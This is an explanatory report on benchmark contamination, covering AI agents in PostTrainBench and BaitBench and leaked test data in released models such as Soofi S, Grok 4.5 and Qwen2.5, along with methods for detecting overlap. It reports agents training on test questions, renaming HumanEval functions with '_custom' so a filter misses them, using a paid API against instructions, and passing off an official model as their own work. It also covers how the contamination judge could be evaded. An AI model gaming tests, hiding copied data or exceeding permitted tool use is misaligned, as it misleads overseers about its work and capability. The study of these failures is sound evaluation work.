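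The error casts some doubt on one of the paper's main results, which involves the same agent and benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 to score 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's own version. The run evidently passed the judge, since a flagged run would have received the base model's score, which averaged 1.5% on BFCL. A score of 89% is plausible without a leak, because BFCL is a narrow task and the official version of SmolLM3, another of the four models, gets 84%. But the result depends on the judge having read that run's code correctly.

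### Mistakes, forgotten rules and knowing violations

GPT-5.1 Codex Max seems to have made an honest mistake in using the "train" subset. GPT models' traces contain reminders to avoid leaking evaluation data, and an agent trying to follow that rule could easily have chosen a subset named "train". Opus 4.6 may also not have known that CodeFeedback contained HumanEval problems.

MiniMax's comment about overfitting to GPQA and Opus's note about exact BFCL samples make this explanation unlikely, since they show that both agents knew they were training on benchmark questions. The comments do not show whether the agents still had the rule in mind when they wrote them.

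Long sessions can push early instructions out of the text a model can still read. Some of the evaluations gave agents a key to OpenAI's paid service and told them to use it only for scoring. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it could not use the service to generate training data. At about hour seven, after several failed attempts at training, it did so without mentioning the restriction. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of its context. If so, repeating the rules during a run might prevent some violations.

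The renamed HumanEval functions are the best evidence of concealment. Adding "_custom" teaches the model nothing useful but makes the copies harder to spot. Still, the agent may have mistaken a renamed problem for a new one. In other cases the agents were quite open. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official instruction-following version of a Qwen model as its own work, and explained in the script that all its training attempts had produced garbage.

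Agents also sometimes corrected themselves. In one run, Claude noticed that the official version of Qwen3-1.7B was good at function calling, but returned to the base model after rereading its instructions.

### A filter that looks for function names

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own contamination filter when it trained Gemma 3 for HumanEval. Each HumanEval problem gives the start of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model completes it. Claude listed more than 70 of the benchmark's function names, such as "has_close_elements", and discarded any training example that defined a function with a listed name.

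It then tried to train on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time, and cut the number to 20,000, later raising it to 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3% in just over nine hours.

The filter was a sensible precaution and would have caught plain copies of the listed problems, but the list apparently covered less than half of HumanEval's 164 problems. The filter also searches for the exact name followed by an opening bracket, so a copy named "has_close_elements_custom" would get past it. Opus 4.6 made that change in another run, and it would have got past Opus 4.5's filter. The filter would also miss a solution in another programming language, or a reworded problem with a new function name. Yang and colleagues found that training on reworded HumanEval problems can more than double a model's score.

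Function names can also cause false alarms, because HumanEval includes functions called "add" and "is_prime", which many harmless programs also define. A filter that compares longer runs of text would avoid most of these false alarms and would still catch the "_custom" copies, though not a thorough rewording.

### Do more capable agents break the rule more often?

Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to exploit a test. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs.

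Part of that lead comes from the number of runs. The paper attributes one substantive flag to GPT-5.3 Codex, which leaves about ten for Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and an unnamed fifth agent. Kimi and MiniMax had only 28 runs each. If the fifth agent also had 28, the combined rate for these three was about 12%, close to Opus's 14%.

Opus's flags were also concentrated on HumanEval, which accounted for eight of its 12 flags but only 12 of its 84 runs. None of the flags involved SmolLM3, so if each flag stands for a separate run, the judge flagged eight of Opus's nine HumanEval runs with the other three models. On the other benchmarks, it flagged four of 72 runs. The overall rate of 14% describes neither HumanEval nor the other benchmarks well. Rank and colleagues wonder whether Opus had no flags with SmolLM3 because that model seemed easier to train, but the contrast with the other models rests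 largely on three HumanEval runs.

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models as agents on three small prediction tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on a hidden one. In one task, the same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their past values. That doesn't work in the hidden test, where all of them are new. Two AI judges decided whether each submitted solution relied on the shortcut. The table compares the two studies.

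| Agent | PostTrainBench score | Contamination flags | BaitBench, all runs | BaitBench, runs with a logged experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 in 84 runs | 76.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | 0 in 84 runs | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | not given | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (high) | 17.8% | 1, reasoning setting not given | not tested | not tested |
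| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | not given | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | number not given, 28 runs | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | number not given, 28 runs | not tested | not tested |

The contamination flags do not support the suggestion. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as high as Opus 4.6 with no flags, while two of the weakest agents had several between them. The BaitBench rates fit the suggestion a little better, but Sonnet 4.6 used the shortcuts more often than two agents with higher scores. Kimi's low rate partly reflects how often it did no work, since 99 of its 178 judged runs contained no logged experiment. AISI and Kouremetis and colleagues, who studied security exercises, found no clear link either.

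Such rates depend heavily on the task. Gemini, for example, never trained on test data in PostTrainBench but used the planted shortcuts in most of its BaitBench runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because BaitBench also counts solutions that came to rely on the shortcut through ordinary optimisation, with no intent to cheat.

More capable agents may break rules in ways that are harder to detect, but so far the main evidence for this in PostTrainBench is one case of renamed functions.

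Newer agents have since scored higher, with the best reaching 27.9% in the version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The PostTrainBench website added Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but still reported the earlier contamination counts, so it does not show whether these agents broke the rule more or less often than earlier ones.

### What the judge could miss

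Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may make errors in both directions, but they give no error rate. The judge was instructed to treat unclear cases as violations, which probably led to some false alarms. The audit probably also missed some leaks through intermediate datasets, because the judge worked from the agent's code, and a script that loads CodeFeedback looks harmless unless the judge has information about the dataset's contents or looks them up.

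The judge also came from the same developer as several of the agents. Prasad and colleagues tested their own judges for leniency towards models from the same company and found no significant effect, which is mildly reassuring.

Some tricks fell outside the judge's two questions. Gemini 3 Pro once changed a trained model's configuration so that the evaluation script would use a different chat template, the format in which a model receives messages, and mentioned the change in its final message. According to the PostTrainBench changelog, the team later repeated affected runs by five agents that had edited the template.

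The penalty also makes the scores harder to interpret. An agent that fails to improve the model and one that cheats both get the base model's score. If the judge flagged eight of Opus 4.6's 12 HumanEval runs, most of its results on that benchmark are just the base model's score. Readers who see only the averages, as on Epoch AI's chart of the leaderboard data, cannot tell how many runs were penalized.

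### One score to maximise

*To Train or To Game*, an essay about the benchmark, argues that the easiest way to improve the score is often illegitimate and that the penalty only corrects the result afterwards. The prompt supports this criticism. It tells agents to maximize performance and forbids training on test data, but it doesn't mention the judge or the penalty, so neither could deter an agent.

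Knowing about the penalty might not have deterred cheating either. Suppose a base model scores 10%, honest training raises this to 50%, and training on the test set raises it to 95%. If an agent that is caught receives the base model's 10%, cheating gives a higher score on average unless the judge catches more than 53% of cases.

The written rule against training on test data seems to reduce cheating. In a small preliminary experiment, Prasad and colleagues removed it and three other rules from the PostTrainBench prompt. Agents then cheated in four of five HumanEval runs, with scores of 70% to 99%. In four runs with the original prompt, none cheated and the best score was 67.7%. If the rules had no effect, all four cheating runs would fall in the group without them only about 4% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and time limits differed between runs.

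They then asked Opus 4.6 to log its experiments, still without giving it the rules. It cheated in two of three GSM8K runs without the request and in none of three with it, a difference that chance alone would produce one time in five. In BaitBench, where agents already kept a log, asking them to assess the validity of each experiment did not change how often they cheated. A written warning against shortcuts lowered that rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

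A more structured approach gives the agent fewer opportunities to use test data. In *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) let an agent choose datasets, data-generation prompts and training settings, while fixed software does the training. They used six of the PostTrainBench benchmarks. Their rules also forbid altered versions of test questions, and the software rejects any HealthBench data that contain the official grading criteria or a canary string. The software keeps a fingerprint of every source so others can check which data the agent used.

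The system also has a cleaner way to learn from a model's errors, without looking at the questions in the target benchmark. To improve a model's science answers for GPQA, it tested the model on 500 questions from ARC, a different benchmark. The model got 97 wrong, and the system produced verified corrections for 96 of them to use as training data.

Even under these restrictions, the system raised Qwen3-1.7B to an average of 41.1% with GPT-5.4 as the agent, compared with 15.4% for the best of the less structured systems that Liu and colleagues tested under the same rules. But the safeguards they list mostly check a source's format and role, so a dataset with a few reworded test questions could get through. The system also tries up to 17 combinations of data and settings and keeps the one that scores best on the target benchmarks. This can inflate the final score, just as choosing a prompt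 based on the test items can.

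## Released models trained on test questions

The models that agents trained in PostTrainBench existed only for the experiment, but developers have made similar mistakes with models they later released to the public. Someone has to find the leak after release, often without access to the training data.

### Soofi S and the GPQA questions

Soofi S is a model for German and English with about 32 billion parameters. A consortium of German research institutes and companies trained it on roughly 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026. When the consortium released the model in July, it reported the highest average scores of any fully open model in both languages. Developers of a fully open model publish its weights and either its training data or enough detail to rebuild that data.

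Within days, people who looked through the published data found test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The consortium's revised technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), explains how the questions got there. For the second phase of training, the consortium had assembled a dataset called QA-base, which it intended to hold paraphrased questions from the train splits of 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Training on such questions teaches a model the format of common tests, and the report cites similar practices by the developers of Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3.

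The software that assembled QA-base selected data by split name. GPQA consists entirely of test questions, but on Hugging Face they have the default label "train". The software therefore collected them along with the real training questions, and QA-base contains them as English paraphrases and in machine-translated German. The agent that trained models on BFCL's evaluation data also mistook data labelled "train" for training data.

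After the discovery, the consortium checked the source files of all 25 benchmarks and found three more whose only published split is called "train" or "validation": TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BLiMP (grammar) and the Inverse Scaling tasks (on which larger models tend to do worse). The consortium had not reported scores on these three, but it disclosed them so that nobody who later tests Soofi S on them mistakes the result for ability.

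The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) relays the consortium's point that the affected data make up a tiny fraction of the whole. All of QA-base is indeed only about 0.05% of the second-phase data, but the share of the benchmark that leaked is what matters, and a few hundred short questions are enough to leak the whole benchmark. The mixture also repeated QA-base ten times in roughly the last quarter of training, and the Hubble experiments showed that leaks this late tend to last.

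The paraphrasing may have limited how much the test questions inflated scores, as it did for the Hubble models. But paraphrasing seems to help far less when a model can already solve some of the problems, and Soofi S probably could.

### How much of the lead came from GPQA

The consortium recalculated its averages without GPQA for all 16 models in the comparison. The changes roughly show how much GPQA contributed to the lead over the next-best fully open model.

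| Average | Soofi S at release | Next-best fully open model | Lead at release | Lead after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1 | Olmo 3 32B, 67.3 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| German | 79.1 | Apertus 70B, 72.8 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Soofi S stayed first in both languages but lost nearly half of its English lead. GPQA alone probably accounts for only part of that loss, because the recalculation dropped a whole group of benchmarks, including GPQA, that the first version of the report had called "held-out". Soofi S had done well on the whole group.

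The leak may not explain all of Soofi S's advantage on GPQA either. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the second phase, when the consortium also switched to better training data overall. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but was trained on different data, scored 33.8%. These figures suggest that the leak added at most about 10 or 11 points on GPQA-Diamond. Some of that gain may be real, since Soofi S beat Nemotron by 15 points on competition mathematics problems with no known leak. To measure the accuracy without the leak, the consortium would have to repeat the last quarter of the training without QA-base.

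The consortium had tracked the GPQA score during training and noticed nothing odd. Droste and colleagues report that the score rose gradually, with no jump when the leaked questions entered the training data, and by no more than scores on some other benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so each measurement has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a leak that adds a point or two between measurements is too small to detect.

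The revised report withdraws the GPQA scores in both languages and the held-out averages. The consortium also published a cleaned version of QA-base and described the incident on the model and dataset download pages. The corrections do not include retraining, so the model is still contaminated.

For future models, the consortium has introduced two checks. The first is a list of the parts of each dataset that are suitable for training according to the original publication, whatever their label on Hugging Face. This would have prevented the GPQA leak. The second check searches the final training mixture for n-gram overlap with the benchmarks that the consortium uses for evaluation. On its own, this would probably have missed most of the GPQA questions, because they were paraphrased or in German by then. It also wouldn't cover TruthfulQA, BLiMP or the Inverse Scaling tasks, which the consortium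 doesn't use for evaluation.

According to The Decoder, the company Ellamind confirmed the model's results on its own test data, which it had deliberately kept private. This is a sensible way to check for leaks, but Ellamind is a member of the consortium. The team has also made about 152,000 individual results available for outsiders to examine.

In the report, Soofi S narrowly beat Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP, two old and widely copied programming benchmarks, but trailed it by 7 points on LBPP, a newer one whose makers took precautions against contamination. Soofi S's training data may contain more material that resembles the old benchmarks, or Soofi S may be worse at harder problems.

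### SWE-bench Verified

Nobody outside the big AI companies can search their training data the way people searched Soofi S's. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a different approach, using one model to prompt others about the benchmark. OpenAI released the benchmark, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, in 2024. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

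It gave two reasons, faulty tests and contamination, and investigated them separately. Each task comes with hidden tests that a model's fix must pass. The company picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. If any of them found a fault, another team checked it. They concluded that 59.4% of these tasks, or 82, had serious faults:

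- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix doesn't need. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra work. One task described a single bug, but its tests also checked the fixes for two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If passing them required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining gap of 2.7 percentage points is a poor measure of how good the models are at programming.

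Faulty tests lower the scores of models that weren't trained on the answers, but they also make leaks easier to notice. A model can't normally guess an arbitrary name that the tests require, so if it uses the right one, it may have been trained on the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning dated the parameter's introduction to around version 4.1 or 4.2 of the web framework Django, which roughly matches Django's release notes.

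Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. This is the closest thing in the analysis to an estimate of inflation, but it could be too high or too low. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the names, and may also have memorized solutions to ordinary tasks that it could have solved anyway.

### What the three models remembered

To look for contamination more broadly, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The procedure had four steps:

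1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the original fix and the tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it tried different prompts to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could also write the first words of the model's reply.
3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. People then reviewed the examples that the company published.

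All three models produced some strong cases, but the published examples are not equally convincing.

The best evidence comes from Gemini. The prompt contained only the task's ID, which is the project's name and a number. Gemini replied with a close version of the task's description and the correct change to two lines of code, including their line numbers. It could hardly have worked out the description or the change from the ID alone.

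Claude named the right file and function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code almost exactly. But the fix removed these lines, so they had been in the Astropy project's public code before the fix. Claude could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the fix or the benchmark. An agent working on the task gets the same lines anyway.

GPT-5.2 received the ID and part of the description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. It proposed returning early if the username or the password is missing, the same condition as in the original fix. The company describes this as the exact fix, but GPT-5.2 put the condition a few lines too early. The original code first checks whether the username was supplied under another name, such as "email". GPT-5.2's version returns before that check, so people who sign in by email could be locked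 out. The model may well have memorized the condition, but a competent programmer could also have guessed it from the description.

More importantly, the analysis omits how many tasks produced strong evidence for each model. It therefore shows that all three models had seen some of the material, but not how large c is or which model gained most. It also can't show whether the models learned the material from copies of the benchmark or from the projects' own public history. That distinction doesn't matter to a user with a new bug, because neither source contains the fix.

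OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro is therefore a better choice for testing models without web access, but not for testing agents that can look up many of its fixes online.

### Grok 4.5 and Cursor's own code

A benchmark can leak even if its owner never publishes it. According to Epoch AI, the tasks in CursorBench, Cursor's private benchmark, come from real sessions with its coding tool. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, and disclosed in a footnote to the launch announcement that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase. Cursor wrote that this gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench, that the exact impact was unclear, and that it had removed the data for future models.

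The size of the advantage depends partly on the snapshot's date. If it dates from after the work in a CursorBench task, it may contain the finished solution. An earlier snapshot would only have made the model familiar with the code, which would still help on CursorBench but wouldn't help Cursor's customers with their own code.

The snapshot may not be the only overlap. Cursor says that the training data included trillions of tokens from interactions between developers and agents in its product, which is also where the benchmark's tasks come from. A company that trains and tests on its users' sessions has to keep the test sessions out of the training data, and outsiders cannot check whether it has.

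It is also slightly unclear what happened to the affected scores. The newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*, reports that Cursor removed them from the launch and that SpaceXAI published no model card, the document where developers usually describe a model's training and testing. But a caption on one of Cursor's pages lists CursorBench among the Grok 4.5 results. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor reports 48.6% on the newer CursorBench 4.1. That score can't show how much the snapshot helped Grok 4.5, because both the model and the test had changed.

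### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

A 2025 dispute about leaked test questions began with a suspiciously large gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the test split of MATH, which has been public since 2021. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Random rewards did not have this effect on Llama and OLMo models.

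Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had strengthened Qwen's useful habit of writing a short computer program while solving a problem. Qwen did this more often after training, even with random rewards.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation: the model had already seen the problems. They gave it the first 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. The model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, its rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these reliably improved the model when the rewards were correct, but not when they were random.

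The completions are strong evidence that many of the problems were in Qwen's training data. The Qwen team had reported filtering that data for overlaps with test questions, so copies seem to have got past the filter. But a model can complete a question without knowing its answer, and the test doesn't show how much of the MATH-500 score came from memory. Both explanations could also be true, since a model can remember a problem and write a program to solve it.

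Later experiments make the leak a more plausible cause of the strange gains. Kocyigit and Yildirim found in 2026 that the effect of leaked questions can fade during pretraining and return after reinforcement learning. Random rewards might similarly bring out answers that the model has partly memorized.

Many researchers were using Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 to compare training methods. Unlike the other leaks, this one could therefore make a useless training method look effective, in addition to making an ordinary model look good.

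### Why the known cases are a biased sample

| Case | How the test material got in | Who found it | What outsiders could examine | What the developers or testers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S and GPQA | a test set labelled "train" | people reading the training data | training data, weights and individual results | withdrew scores, cleaned the dataset, added checks |
| Three models and SWE-bench Verified | public code, and possibly copies of the benchmark | OpenAI | only the models' answers | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
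| Grok 4.5 and CursorBench | a snapshot of private code | the companies that trained it | neither the data nor the benchmark | removed the data for future models, updated the benchmark |
| Qwen2.5 and MATH-500 | probably copies on the web | outside researchers | weights, but not training data | researchers tested methods on new problems |

Soofi S has the best-documented leak of the four, and the consortium made the most thorough corrections, mostly because the project is open. Anyone could search QA-base for GPQA questions, trace them to a wrongly labelled split and see how often the training repeated them. The Decoder reports that project members cite the incident as evidence that the open approach works. They have an interest in saying so, but they are right that nobody could have found this leak so directly in a closed model.

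Olmo 3, one of the models that Soofi S overtook, also has public training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched that data by meaning instead of exact wording and found near-equivalents of 78% of the problems in a CodeForces benchmark of competitive programming. Outside researchers can't run that search on Gemma 3 or Ministral 3, which were also in the Soofi S comparison, because their developers have released only the weights. Removing GPQA from every model's average was fair, but the remaining benchmarks may still favour models whose training data contains test questions that outsiders can't detect.

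A list of known cases is therefore a misleading guide to which models have leaks. Suppose 20 models have open training data and 80 don't, and half of each group has a serious leak. If outsiders find 60% of the leaks in the open group and 5% in the closed group, they will know of six open models with leaks and two closed ones. Open models would then make up three quarters of the known cases, even though they are no more likely to have leaks and closed models account for 40 of the 50 leaks.

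Releasing the training data also changes which kinds of leak people find. Without the data, outsiders usually notice a leak only if the model can recite test material or scores suspiciously well on it. The GPQA leak in Soofi S consisted of paraphrases and translations, and the resulting score gain looked like ordinary progress even to the people who trained the model. If the consortium had kept its data private, the GPQA result would probably still be in its report.

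One drawback of publishing training data is that it can spread leaked test questions. Until the consortium cleaned QA-base, anyone could download it as a set of supposedly safe practice questions, even though it contained paraphrased GPQA items. The cleanup didn't change copies people had already made, and a search for science questions could still return one of them.

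## Searching text for copies of test questions

People found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's published training data by looking through it, but nobody can read trillions of tokens, so auditors normally use a program to compare the training data with a benchmark and list the passages that match. The results depend heavily on what the program counts as a match.

### How an n-gram search works

The usual method looks for n-gram overlap, in five steps:

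1. The program normalises both texts. It converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, so that "Solar System?" and "solar system" count as the same words.
2. It slides a window of n words along each test question, one word at a time. A question of L words yields L − n + 1 n-grams.
3. It stores these n-grams in an index, a table that lists which questions contain each one.
4. It goes through the training data and looks up every run of n words in the index.
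5. For each document, it works out what share of a question's n-grams turned up, and flags the document if that share reaches a threshold. Some audits flag a single match.

Take an invented test question of ten words: "Which planet in our solar system has the shortest day?" (The answer is Jupiter.) Suppose the training data contains these five texts:

- an exact copy on a quiz page
- a copy with one word changed: "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?"
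- a paraphrase: "On which planet of the solar system is a day shortest?"
- a German translation: "Welcher Planet in unserem Sonnensystem hat den kürzesten Tag?"
- a harmless sentence: "Mercury is the smallest planet in our solar system."

The table shows how many of the question's n-grams each text contains.

| Text | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 5 | n = 8 | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 9 of 9 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 10 words |
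| One word changed | 7 of 9 | 5 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 6 words |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 2 words |
| German translation | 1 of 9 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 2 words |
| Harmless sentence | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 5 words |

At n = 8, changing "our" to "the" makes the program miss the copy, because the fourth word falls inside all three windows. At n = 13, another common choice, the program can't test the question, which has only ten words. Short n-grams catch the edited copy, but they also match the sentence about Mercury, and they match it better than they match the paraphrase. When n is 2 or more, no threshold flags the paraphrase without also flagging the sentence about Mercury. Single words barely separate the two, since the paraphrase contains seven of the question's ten words and the sentence about Mercury contains six.

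A copy of a longer question can still be found after more editing. A 60-word question contains 48 runs of 13 consecutive words, and editing one word changes at most 13 of them.

Developers run into the same trade-off. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, reports that a rule based on four-character runs threw out 92% to 96% of candidate training examples, so the developers replaced it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) measured the overlap between a training set for AI agent safety and two benchmarks at seven run lengths. Short runs often matched because they were ordinary English, but at length 10 the overlap was zero. Even runs of eight tokens can be stock phrases. In *SRPO* (2026), a search for MATH-500 problems flagged three, all because of expressions such as "find the value of x such that".

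Better scoring helps reduce such false alarms. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a search that starts from a shared run of eight tokens and extends the match token by token. Rare n-grams count for more than common ones, so "in our solar system" would add little, and short questions have to match more closely than long ones. The program also scores the question, the answer and any accompanying passage separately, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies everything. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a rule that needs less computation. It takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and drops any training example that contains at least half of them.

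Normalisation can also go further than removing capitals and commas. *daVinci-Prover* (2026) strips comments and proofs from theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, and replaces each theorem's name with a neutral one, before comparing the statements. A search that did the same with function names would have caught the HumanEval copies that an agent in PostTrainBench disguised by adding "_custom" to the names.

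### The longest shared passage

Another measure is the longest common substring, the longest unbroken run that two texts share. The auditor normalises it by dividing its length by that of the test question. In the planet example, this gives 1.0 for the exact copy, 0.6 for the copy with one changed word, 0.5 for the harmless sentence and 0.2 for both the paraphrase and the translation. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore catch the edited copy but not the harmless sentence, though their scores differ by only 0.1.

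This measure doesn't require a fixed n, but it compares texts in pairs, which is far too slow for every combination of question and document. Developers therefore tend to use it as a second step. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) rejects a training example if it shares a run of 13 tokens with a test item and has an LCS ratio of at least 0.60 with that item. This removed 23 examples. The planet question would probably never have reached the second step, because it is too short for the first step to flag.

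LCS can also stand for longest common subsequence, which allows gaps. Small edits lower this score less, and the changed copy gets 0.9. But like the other version, it cannot detect a thorough rewording. It gives the paraphrase and the sentence about Mercury the same score, 0.5, because each shares five words with the question in the same order.

### Searching by meaning

Comparing embeddings instead of words can find paraphrases. If the embedding model covers German, the translation should also have an embedding close to the original's. But so would "Which planet in our solar system has the longest day?", which has a different answer. A second model therefore has to check whether the two texts in each close pair pose the same problem.

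Spiesberger and colleagues used this method to search Olmo 3's training data for problems from MBPP and CodeForces. Embedding about 260 GB of text, only 1% of the pretraining data, took two days on eight H100 processors. For each test problem, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of the texts and had a Gemini model classify them. Similarity alone was a poor guide, since only 60% to 85% of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates.

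The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when there are many candidates. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless pairs, the chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates is 63%. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, but the error rates above are for the first judge alone. On MBPP, false alarms can't explain the result, because about 40% of the close candidates were duplicates. On CodeForces, they confirmed only 1,150 pairs across 468 problems. Their finding that about three quarters of those problems have a duplicate is therefore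 more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, which could make the estimate too high or too low.

They then tested how many of the confirmed pairs the usual filters would have removed:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Shared run of 50 characters, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
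| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These figures probably understate how well the filters work, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered part of this data and may have removed the copies that are easiest to catch.

The definition of a duplicate is also very broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. One MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string, and its match is the standard exercise of finding the part of a list with the largest sum. Practising the second problem would help a student with the first, but few teachers would call that a leak. The match for another task, on the volume of a sphere, is a C function that returns the wrong volume because it divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers.

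Still, the same project found that Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the developers reported scores. Any n-gram search of that data would have found them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers concentrated their decontamination on midtraining, an earlier stage. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this to the copies, though the rest of the training at that stage could also account for some of the rise. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

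Using a model as a filter also creates a dependency. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) points out that Nvidia removes training examples for its Nemotron models if an embedding model from Alibaba's Qwen family places them close to certain programming problems. Nemotron's training data therefore depends partly on the Qwen model's measure of similarity.

### Canary strings

A canary string is much easier to search for than the test questions themselves. Every file of a benchmark contains the same string, so one exact search covers the whole benchmark, without an index of questions or a threshold. False alarms are rare because a long random string almost never occurs by chance, although a web page that explains the canary may also include it.

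The method works only if each copy keeps the canary string, and many don't. Han and colleagues found that some people who re-uploaded restricted benchmarks had removed it. Someone who quotes one question in a blog post has no reason to include the string, and the web page that the benchmark's makers took the question from never had it. The string can also be lost by accident when someone converts a file to another format, or splits it into shorter documents, because only the document with the header keeps the string after a split.

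Finding a canary string is strong evidence that a benchmark file, or something made from it, is in the data, but it doesn't show which questions are there. Failing to find one is weak evidence that the data is clean. Canary strings also help only if developers search for them and act on the results.

### GPT-3 and matches that did not matter

OpenAI's 2020 analysis of GPT-3 was an early large n-gram audit, and it shows why a match doesn't necessarily raise a score. The company had tried to remove overlaps with its benchmarks before training, but a bug left some in place, and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers instead made a clean version of each benchmark by dropping every item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. They dropped shorter items if the whole item appeared in the data. They then compared the model's scores on the clean and full versions.

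The search flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. On three reading-comprehension benchmarks, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given, the search flagged over 90%. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers, so GPT-3 had trained only on text that it would be given in the test anyway. Similarly, the search flagged a quarter of a German–English translation test, but the matches were snippets of news in one language, without translations.

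Other matches were real. The training data contained 132 puzzles from the Winograd test, in a different format, and GPT-3 scored 2.6% lower on the clean version. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the search flagged 29% of the items and the clean score was 3 points lower. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged items were easier. They couldn't prove it and marked the result with an asterisk. LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, had substantial real overlap with the training data, but the clean score was almost the same.

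The search estimated c in the inflation formula, and a large c raised scores little where b − a was close to zero. But spillover and differences in difficulty can distort the comparison of clean and full scores, as they can any comparison of leaked and unleaked items.

### Test questions in web crawls

While OpenAI searched one company's training data, *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made large parts of the web searchable for anyone. Such searches usually index the test questions, but this system indexes the training text, so people can look up benchmarks created after the index was built. Its compressed index, a type common in genetics, takes up 44% as much space as the original text. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on one machine.

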